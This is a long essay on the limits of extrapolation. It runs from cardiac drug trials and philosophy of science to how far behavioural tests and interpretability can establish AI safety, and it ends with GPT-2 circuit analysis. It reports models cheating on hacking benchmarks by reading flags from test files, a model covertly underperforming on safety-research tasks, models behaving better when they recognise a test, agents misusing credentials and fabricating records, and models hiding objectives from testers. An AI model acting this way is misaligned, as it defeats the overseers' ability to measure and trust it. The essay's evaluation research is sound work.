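A finding from one group of people may not hold for another. Most patients in the arrhythmia trial had enrolled within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about a fifth had hearts that pumped normally. Yet for more than three decades, doctors have avoided flecainide in patients with almost any structural heart disease. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argue that such broad avoidance goes beyond the evidence. If the drug is dangerous mainly in muscle that is short of blood, it may be safe for some patients with old, stable damage. But they admit that most of the newer data come from observational studies, which are prone to confounding. In one of these studies, patients with blocked arteries did considerably worse on drugs in flecainide's class than on an alternative.

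It would help to know whether the same mechanism operates in both groups, but finding out can make the original study unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Suppose chemical X causes disease Y in rats by producing substance Z. To be sure the finding applies to people, we might check that X produces Z in people and that Z causes Y in people. But then we would already know that X causes Y in people and would not need the rats. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, concludes that a good method of extrapolation must work with only partial information about the target.

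Steel's own method is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that any effect has to pass through. His main example is aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes it too, and researchers could not ethically settle the question by feeding people aflatoxins.

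As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice broke the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also produced the same kind of mutation in live rats as in human cells in a dish. The rat was therefore a better guide to humans than the mouse, and the researchers reached this conclusion without tracing the whole process in people.

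Khosrowi thinks this works better for explaining what has already happened than for predicting the effects of something new. People had already been exposed to aflatoxins, so researchers had cases to study. But suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one country, and a government wants to know if they would do so in a second country where nobody has had one. The nets help only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. There can be no data yet on what people in the second country do with free nets. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net, but people do not always predict their own behaviour correctly.

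### Patients and neural networks

People who test neural networks face similar problems. Researchers might find a circuit that makes a language model refuse dangerous requests, but another part of the network could override it on some inputs, just as hunger can cancel out the effect of exercise on weight. They might also suppress an internal signal that accompanies dishonest answers. They would still need to check the model's answers, because the signal might be only a symptom, or suppressing it might do damage elsewhere.

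The extrapolator's circle also applies to testing models. Developers test a model to learn how it will behave in use, but the surest way to show that the tests resemble use is to watch the model in use. For rare or dangerous situations, they are trying to avoid having to do this. If a situation has never arisen, they are in the same position as the government with no data on bed nets.

Networks are much easier to experiment on than patients. The doctors in the arrhythmia trial could not give the same patient a drug and a placebo at the same time, so they needed hundreds of patients in each group to even out the differences between people. A researcher can run a network twice on the same input, changing a single activation the second time and keeping everything else the same, including any random choices, so no confounder can explain a difference in the output. The researcher can also undo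 the change, repeat it on thousands of other inputs, and expect the same results from every exact copy of the network. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about untested inputs, where a change that was harmless on thousands of others could still be harmful, just as flecainide was far more dangerous in some hearts than in others.

Medicine has the advantage that bodies resemble one another. Rats and humans inherited many of their mechanisms from common ancestors, and what doctors learn about one person's liver is usually true of the next person's. Researchers cannot assume a similar resemblance between networks, even those trained on the same task, as He and colleagues found with thirty small networks.

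Patients can also respond to being studied, but a double-blind trial deals with this quite well. Everyone in the arrhythmia trial knew they were in a trial, so any effect of knowing this was about the same in the drug and placebo groups and could not explain the difference in deaths. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Comparing two groups of test results does not remove this problem if testers want to know how the model behaves outside tests. For that, they would need a test that the model could not tell apart from ordinary use.

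## What behavioural evaluation can confirm

A test that a language model could never tell apart from ordinary use would be hard to build, but an imperfect test can still provide good evidence. Suppose a model solves 60 of the 100 problems in a test of computer hacking. To conclude that it would hack about as well outside the test, the testers need four auxiliary assumptions:

- The problems measure hacking skill, and not something else, such as skill at finding published answers.
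- The testers tried hard enough to get the model to do its best.
- The grader, which is often another language model, marked the answers correctly.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in use. This is the representativeness assumption.

### Checking the assumptions

Hacking tests usually ask a model to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 such problems to 22 models and checked every run for cheating. With ordinary instructions, the models found the flag in 41.5 per cent of runs on average, but in only 26.1 per cent without cheating. In the other successful runs they cheated, for example by looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the testing software's files. Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat and warned that cheating would count as failure. Under the strictest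 instructions, eight models still passed some problems by cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute found less cheating when it tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute treats these figures as minimums because the language model that checked the runs may have missed some cases. In both studies, a pass was weaker evidence of hacking skill than it appeared.

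A low score can also be misleading. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra pairs of matching programming tasks. Astra met about 16 per cent of the marking criteria when the instructions described the work as making AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent when they described it as safety research. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and that Astra might have found the safety tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly. Whatever the reason, someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do.

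Doubts about a grader raise Duhem's problem. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes running tests for cheating on Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The model hardly cheated on most of them. When the grader did report cheating, peralice read the model's explanations, found them convincing and suspected a bug in the grader. But the grader was right. The model's descriptions of its solutions used different numbers from its code, and the differences mattered. Reading more explanations could not have settled whether the model or the grader was at fault, but comparing them with the code did.

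### Why success is firmer evidence than failure

If someone plays a difficult piano piece well, we can be fairly sure they can play it. If they play it badly, they may lack the ability, but they may also be tired, nervous or not trying. Tests of language models have the same asymmetry, because a model that lacks an ability is unlikely to pass a difficult test of it, while a model that has the ability may still fail.

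Suppose a model that can do a task succeeds in a given test half the time, because the testers' instructions don't always bring out its ability. Suppose also that a model that can't do the task succeeds 2 per cent of the time, by luck or cheating. A success then favours ability by 0.5 / 0.02, or 25 to 1. A failure favours inability by only 0.98 / 0.5, or about 2 to 1. The table compares this case with one in which the testers try harder to bring out the ability and one in which cheating is common.

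| | Chance of success if able | Chance of success if unable | Success favours ability by | Failure favours inability by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary effort | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 2 |
| More effort | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 20 |
| Ordinary effort, common cheating | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 |

Testers who want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore have to work hard to help it succeed. If they make only an ordinary effort, its failure is weak evidence. The last row shows that success is no longer stronger evidence than failure when a model that lacks the ability has an easy way to pass.

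Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to red-teaming. If an attack would draw a harmful answer from a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10 per cent of the time, a single failure favours safety by 9 to 1. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Red-teamers commonly report how often their attacks succeed, but this does not show how well the attacks distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

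### A safety test with numbers

The representativeness assumption matters most when testers want to know how a model will choose to behave, because a model can have a harmful disposition without showing it in the test. Let H be the hypothesis that a model has no harmful disposition, and suppose the testers give H a probability of 0.5 beforehand. If H is true, the model always passes. If H is false, it passes with probability 0.2 when the test is representative and 0.95 when it is not. Let r be the testers' confidence that the test is representative. Then:

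P(pass | not-H) = 0.2r + 0.95(1 − r)

With r at 0.9, this is 0.275, so a pass raises the probability of H to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.275), or 0.78. The table gives the results for lower confidence, and for ten passes on tests that are either all representative or all unrepresentative.

| Confidence that the test is representative | Probability of H after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
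| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

One pass on a test that the testers trust at 0.9 is slightly stronger evidence than ten passes on tests they trust at 0.5. Making a test more realistic may therefore be a better use of time than running it again.

A pass is also some evidence that the test was unrepresentative, because a harmful model can pass an unrepresentative test more easily. Testers should therefore trust the test less after a pass. If r starts at 0.5, one pass lowers it to 0.38.

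The example assumes that a model without a harmful disposition never fails, so a single failure would refute H. In practice, testers would have to rule out a mistake by the grader or a misunderstanding by the model before rejecting H.

### When a model recognises the test

In November 2026, peralice tested the representativeness assumption with a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The experiment added one line to the start of the instructions: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 per cent to 53 per cent.

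The difference affects how strongly a clean record counts as evidence of honesty. Suppose a model completes ten honest runs in a row, and we compare the hypothesis that it is honest with the rival hypothesis that it cheats as often as Fable 5.2 did. Without the extra line, the runs favour honesty by about 64 to 1. With the line, they favour it by only about 2 to 1, because a model that cheats 7 per cent of the time will complete ten runs without cheating almost half the time.

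peralice calls the findings very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. Such tests are expensive, so the experiment used only the change of wording that had looked most revealing in earlier work. The honeypot was obvious and unlike the tasks a model would normally meet. The original title called Fable 5.2 very paranoid, but peralice withdrew that description after a reader's comment. We can be fairly confident that the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating on this task, but not that it would have as large an effect on other tasks.

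It is also unclear whether the line worked because it told the model that this was a test or because it hinted at what the test was for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated these two effects in experiments at OpenAI. When they told a model only that it was in a test, its performance did not change significantly. It did much better when they told it what the test measured, and much worse when they gave it a false purpose.

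Hsu and Arnesen also measured representativeness directly. They took a test of whether models respect warnings during long tasks and compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models they studied did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that correctly guessed what the test was about succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time.

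The test made the models look less safe than they were, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better in tests than in use. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, knowing that a model has recognised a test doesn't tell us how to correct its score. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on its model Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported how often it found internal signs of evaluation awareness, but gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

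### What no failures in 3,000 trials shows

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and it never does anything harmful. If the trials are independent and the model fails at a rate of p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 0.05 when p is 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This means that if the rate were 0.1 per cent or higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of trials would be free of failures. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, because that probability would also depend on what the testers believed beforehand.

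If n trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, using a result that James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Even a low limit can allow many failures if a model is widely used. A rate just below 0.1 per cent would mean nearly a thousand failures in every million conversations.

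This limit, like the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, holds only for the kind of input in the trials, so 3,000 chemistry questions in English set no limit for questions in Thai. Cheating rates also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time in peralice's honeypot and about 10 per cent across all of peralice's tests, but only 4.1 per cent in tests by the company Gray Swan, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the testers' method, the scoring rule and the choice of inputs as well as the model, so there is no single figure for how often a model cheats.

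Counting trials can be misleading. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a dangerous request once and answer it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) measured how often models failed when given the same prompts many times. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with few repetitions, rose with more, and levelled off only after a moderate number. Repeating prompts is therefore worthwhile, but 3,000 trials that repeat 30 prompts 100 times each do not represent 3,000 different situations.

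Clean results are weaker evidence against rarer failures, as with the HP-35's thousand correct answers. Kaur considers a 520-prompt test of two hypotheses, one of which predicts half the harm rate of the other. If the test produces no harmful answers, it favours a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by about 14 to 1, but 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by only 1.3 to 1. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds in favour of the lower one.

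Kaur's comparison shows that one harmful answer can be evidence of safety. If the rate were 1 per cent, we would expect about five harmful answers in 520 trials, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. This reasoning applies to hypotheses about how often a model does harm, but a single confirmed example refutes the hypothesis that a model never gives a certain kind of harmful answer.

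### Inferring a mechanism from behaviour

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour as sensibly as a person. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. Block thought such a machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking when they made the list.

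Any conversation of up to an hour is as likely with this machine as with one that works out its answers, so the judge's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Choosing different questions would not help, because the programmers have prepared for every question. Block concluded that being able to behave sensibly is not enough to make a system intelligent, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

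Block's machine only had to be conceivable, because his point was about what intelligence is. He accepted the objection that it might be physically impossible to build. Even if the judge had only ten possible things to say at each turn, a conversation with 100 turns would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The objection is useful to someone testing a real system. Ruling out the list requires knowing the machine's size as well as the conversation. A language model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so it must produce most of its answers by some method that needs less storage than the list. Many mechanisms remain possible, including some that would respond differently to an unusual input.

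A model that has seen a test's questions and answers during training can score well by remembering them, which is a small version of the problem Block's machine raises. But if testers change the names and numbers in the questions, a model that has only memorised the answers will often fail, while one that can solve the problems should still get them right.

### The absence of hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever it is tested gives the same answers as a model that never had one.

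Seth and Sankarapu think this matters because governments increasingly ask for evidence of this kind. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the European Union's AI Act and a California law on advanced AI. In their view, these texts assume access to evidence about what goes on inside models, but independent testers can usually see only the outputs. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough to show that a model has an ability, or that its bias stays within certain limits, but they object to using the same tests to show the absence of deception or hidden objectives.

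One reply is that other industries manage with such tests. Aircraft makers cannot prove that a plane will never crash, but they can estimate the risk well enough for regulators to approve the plane. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how advanced AI systems fail, and these systems, unlike aircraft, might recognise when they are being tested.

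Their argument is convincing about verification, but behavioural tests can still confirm the absence of a hidden objective to some degree. Suppose testers start with three hypotheses: the model has no hidden objective, it has one but hides it imperfectly and would sometimes reveal it in a test, or it has one and hides it perfectly. The table shows what happens if the model then passes so many tests that imperfect concealment is practically ruled out.

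| Hypothesis | Before | After many passes |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden objective | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Hidden objective, imperfect concealment | 0.40 | Almost 0 |
| Hidden objective, perfect concealment | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Passing the tests makes it much more probable that the model has no hidden objective. It also makes perfect concealment more probable, because it rules out the only hypothesis that predicted a failure. The ratio between the probabilities of the two remaining hypotheses stays at 5 to 1 however many tests of this kind the model passes. To change that ratio, the testers need a different kind of evidence or a reason to assign perfect concealment a lower prior probability.

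To hide an objective perfectly, a model would have to recognise every test or behave well whenever it was unsure. If it could never be sure, it would have to behave well all the time, and its objective would then do little harm. This argument gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests, and it has always been weak against a model that waits for an opportunity no tester could fake.

Seth and Sankarapu name findings that would change their minds, such as testers starting to catch hidden objectives routinely before release without looking inside the models. They also concede that the tools for looking inside are not yet good enough to settle the matter on their own.

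### A review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both abilities, though the argument required it to lack only one.

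This approach does not require evidence about the model's goals. However, it relies on the weaker kind of evidence, because DeepMind inferred from the model's failures that it could not succeed. One of the auxiliary assumptions is that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's published argument. The reviewers judged the tests by asking whether each result was more probable if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They asked whether the tasks were a reasonable measure of the ability to scheme, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether doing badly showed that it would also lack the ability in use.

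DeepMind's tests moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed. They only weakly confirmed that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, the awareness tests covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. It was also unclear what tools and stored information the model would have when DeepMind's staff used it.

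The reviewers decided against publishing likelihood ratios because the figures would have been very subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who worked on the ratios found that doing so made them think harder about the evidence, but the results were not directly useful. Their experience supports Mayo's doubts about whether anyone can supply the figures that Bayesian methods need. The question behind the ratios still helped them distinguish a claim that the tests supported fairly well from one that the tests barely supported.

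They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. If one change that passes ordinary checks can do so much damage, a scheming model might only need to get one such change accepted. No test of Gemini's stealth could remove this doubt, because it concerns an assumption about the world outside the model.

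The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for deploying a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or meant it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and stating many of its own doubts, but concluded that behavioural tests alone could not justify deploying a system capable of severe harm.

### Varied and realistic tests

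The calculation for ten passes assumed that the tests were either all representative or all unrepresentative. Ten passes are much stronger evidence if the tests differ enough that whether one is representative is independent of whether the others are. With confidence of 0.5 that any given test is representative, ten passes then raise the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.996, compared with 0.77 before. Real tests will fall between these two cases, because a model that recognises one artificial situation will probably recognise others.

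OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using fixed tests for known problems, observing models during training and in real use, and having AI agents search for new ways to make a model misbehave. Each method has its own weaknesses. For example, fixed tests are easier for a model to recognise, while monitoring real use covers only the situations that happen to arise. The test of respecting warnings was a poor guide to how often a given model would ignore a warning, but it was useful for comparing models, since those that did better in the test also tended to do better in use.

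Testers can also check whether their tests are representative by predicting how a system will behave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real, de-identified conversations with earlier ChatGPT models and had a new model write the next reply. They counted different kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and later compared the figures with the new model's behaviour in use.

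A language model asked to pick out tests classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.12 per cent of the simulated conversations and 5.38 per cent of the real ones. Across three releases, the predicted and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted whether it would go up or down in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

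The method also had clear failures. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for its predecessor. They were also 21 times too low for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which they think they can reduce.

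These results weaken the objection that testers can never know whether a test is representative. For common kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, testers can make a prediction and then measure its error. Past comparisons of predictions with outcomes give them some grounds for trusting the next prediction before the new model is in use, which avoids part of the extrapolator's circle. These grounds are weaker if the new model has abilities or tools that earlier ones lacked.

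Rare failures are still hard to find. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. OpenAI's auditing agents are meant to find such cases by repeatedly changing the task and adapting to the model's responses. They have caught models using other people's passwords or similar credentials to finish a task, and making up replacement records without telling the user. Each case is firm evidence that a model will behave this way under some conditions. When the agents find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a problem if one existed.

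## What interpretability can confirm

Two networks that always give the same answers can still differ internally, so examining their internals can distinguish between hypotheses that behavioural tests cannot. How much this confirms depends on whether investigators only record activations or also change them.

Researchers have closely studied a simple task that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, can do. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model can continue with "Mary", as most people would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on 100,000 such sentences in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

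They wanted to know how the model does this. It could find all the names so far, discard any that appears twice and write the one that is left. Or it could avoid whichever name came last. Both methods give the right answer on every sentence of this kind, so the model's success isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Three levels of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a network's internals into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation.

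| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with a certain output? | Can we tell from the activations which name is right? |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the output? | If we alter one attention head, does GPT-2 favour the other name? |
| Counterfactual | On this very input, would the output have been different? | Would GPT-2 still have written "Mary" here if that head had done something else? |

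Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues used language models to check 185 claims from 50 papers for this problem. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method could establish. For example, some papers described "the circuit" for a task after showing only that a circuit existed. The figure falls to 47 per cent if such conventional phrases don't count. Both figures measure wording, and the findings may still be sound.

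### Probing

To probe GPT-2 for the right name, we could run it on a thousand sentences about Mary and John and record one layer's activations at the last word. We would label each recording "Mary" or "John", train a simple classifier on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. If it got 95 per cent right, we could be confident that those activations contain information about the right name. We would not know whether GPT-2 uses that information, because no part of the model has to read the activations the way our classifier does.

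Joshi and colleagues describe a case in which a model apparently did not use the information that probes found in its activations. Probes could read parts of speech from BERT, an earlier language model, with more than 97 per cent accuracy. But similar probes could also learn randomly assigned labels, and removing the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on hardly affected BERT's ability to predict words.

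A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies what investigators want to detect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, trained one to predict when GPT-2 small would fail at the name task. They used 300 sentences, of which the model got 61 wrong. Given one failure and one success, the probe identified the failure about 93 per cent of the time. However, 42 of the failures were on sentences in which someone gave "the keys" to someone, compared with only three of the successes. A probe that detected only the word "keys" would have scored 84 per cent, counting ties as half right.

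The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations as a combination of a few features drawn from thousands of candidates. One feature was about 56 times stronger in the failures than in the successes, and a public database labelled it "cryptographic keys". This suggested that GPT-2 was processing door keys as encryption keys and failing to track the names. But when the researchers removed the feature from the 45 sentences about keys, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. When they repeated the study with five random samples of sentences, GPT-2 had difficulty with the sentences about keys every time, but this feature ranked first only once.

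A feature's strong association with an input can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found fifteen features in GPT-2 small that each responded mainly to one name. The more selective of these features tended to have less effect on the output (correlation −0.56).

### Ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what happens without it. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero, but later parts may depend on its usual output, so this can cause damage unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each attention head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removed the information about which name was repeated.

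The researchers measured the effect using the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. This averaged 3.56 in the intact model, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Other experiments had suggested that three heads, which they called name movers, were the main source of the right answer, so they expected the model to fail without these heads. But the measure fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, made up for the loss. The researchers suspected that the other heads could do this because random parts of the network had been switched off during training to make it more robust.

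An ablation with little effect is weaker evidence against a hypothesis than it seems, because other components may compensate. Suppose investigators give a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that certain heads normally produce the answer, and think there is a 0.3 chance that other heads would compensate if those were ablated. If ablating the heads does nothing, the probability of the hypothesis falls only to 0.73, whereas it would fall to zero if compensation were impossible.

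A large effect can mislead in the other direction. Removing a radio's battery silences it, but the battery doesn't determine what the radio plays. Switching off every component that transforms each position separately, except those in the first layer, left GPT-2 unable to do the name task. This shows that GPT-2 needs those components for the task, but not what they contribute to it.

### Activation patching

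In activation patching, investigators replace activations from one run of the model with activations from another:

1. They run the model on a sentence in which John gives the drink, so the right answer is Mary.
2. They run it on the same sentence with Mary giving the drink, so the right answer is John, and record what each head does.
3. They run the first sentence again but, at the last word, replace the output of some chosen heads with the recording from the second.
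4. They check whether the model now favours John.

If the model switches to the answer that the other sentence calls for, those heads carry enough information to change the answer in sentences like these. This result is more informative than one from ablation, because a clumsy intervention can easily make a model worse but is less likely to cause that switch.

Wang and colleagues used a more precise version that changes only what one component passes directly to another, working backwards from the output. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) had the largest direct positive effect on the right name. These heads, the name movers, copy mostly from the position of the right name. When the researchers simulated copying from an arbitrary name, that name was among the five most probable next words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with below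 20 per cent for an average head.

The researchers then investigated why the name movers copied from the right place. They found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 steered the name movers away from the repeated name. They called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, which is the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads depended on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit had 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the measure kept 87 per cent of its original value.

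The circuit may still leave out something that matters. A smaller circuit that left out both the compensating heads and some of the heads that work against the right answer came even closer to the full model. The researchers therefore tried a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, the effect should be the same in both. It was the same for heads chosen at random and for whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found differences of up to 3.09 on the measure that started at 3.56.

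The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 relies on detecting repetition, mentioning Mary a second time before John gives the drink should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without it. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. A model that simply avoided the most recent name would have done just as well with the extra sentence about Mary, so the result supports the idea that GPT-2 detects repetition. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

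### Whether this very answer would have been different

The third level concerns what would have happened in a single case. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and ask whether it would have written "Rome" if its activations in layer 5 had been those for the Colosseum. In Pearl's account, answering this takes three steps. First, we use what happened to work out the background conditions. Then we change the activations, and finally we calculate the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching provides only the second step and that the others need a model of how the variables depend on one another.

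This objection seems too strong for claims about particular activations. Unlike a doctor, a researcher can keep all the background conditions the same: the network's weights, its input and any random choices. Running the sentence again with the Colosseum activations shows what the network would have written.

The objection is much stronger when the claim is about a concept. The claim "If GPT-2 had taken Mary to be the repeated name, it would have written John" does not specify any activations. Someone has to decide which ones would have changed, and different choices may give different answers.

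The name movers also show that a component can cause an output that would have occurred without it. If they had been removed, GPT-2 would usually still have favoured Mary, because other heads would have compensated. But in the actual run, the name movers produced most of the preference for Mary.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would fix it to a single value. If it is not identifiable, collecting more evidence of the same kind will not help. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them, however often, reveals no difference, but a magnet does.

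He and colleagues give an exact example using small networks in which each unit computes whether an odd number of its inputs are on and sometimes gets it wrong. A unit's fidelity runs from 0, if it ignores its inputs, to 1, if it is always right. When two of the units are hidden, recordings of the others depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Researchers can therefore identify only the product from these recordings. They can tell the two cases apart if they set one hidden unit themselves.

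Claims about circuits have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues' larger and smaller circuits both came close to the full model, so closeness to the full model could not identify either one as the model's circuit. Claims about sparse autoencoder features have this difficulty too, because many sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

### What a finite experiment can certify

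He and colleagues also worked out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and how many trials this takes. They define a certificate as a rule that lets investigators stop after any trial and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the chance that the rule will ever let them assert it must be at most a chosen level α, such as 0.05. As with a confidence limit, a claim certified at α = 0.05 does not necessarily have a 95 per cent probability of being true.

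The number of trials depends on how hard it is to rule out the mechanisms that would make the claim false. For each of these, we can calculate how much evidence an average trial provides against it, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The lowest of these figures belongs to the false alternative that is hardest to tell apart from the truth. The information distance D* is this lowest figure when investigators divide their trials among the available experiments in the best possible way:

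D*(θ) = max over w of { min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) }

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a. Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes under θ, and KL is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of θ when θ is true. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that θ′ may approach without reaching.)

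The main theorem assumes that there are finitely many experiments and outcomes, that every outcome is possible under every mechanism, and that similar mechanisms give similar probabilities. Its first two parts are:

- If D* = 0, no certificate is any use. Even if the claim is true and the experiment goes on for ever, the chance of asserting it is at most α, the same limit as if it were false.
- If D* is above 0, any certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

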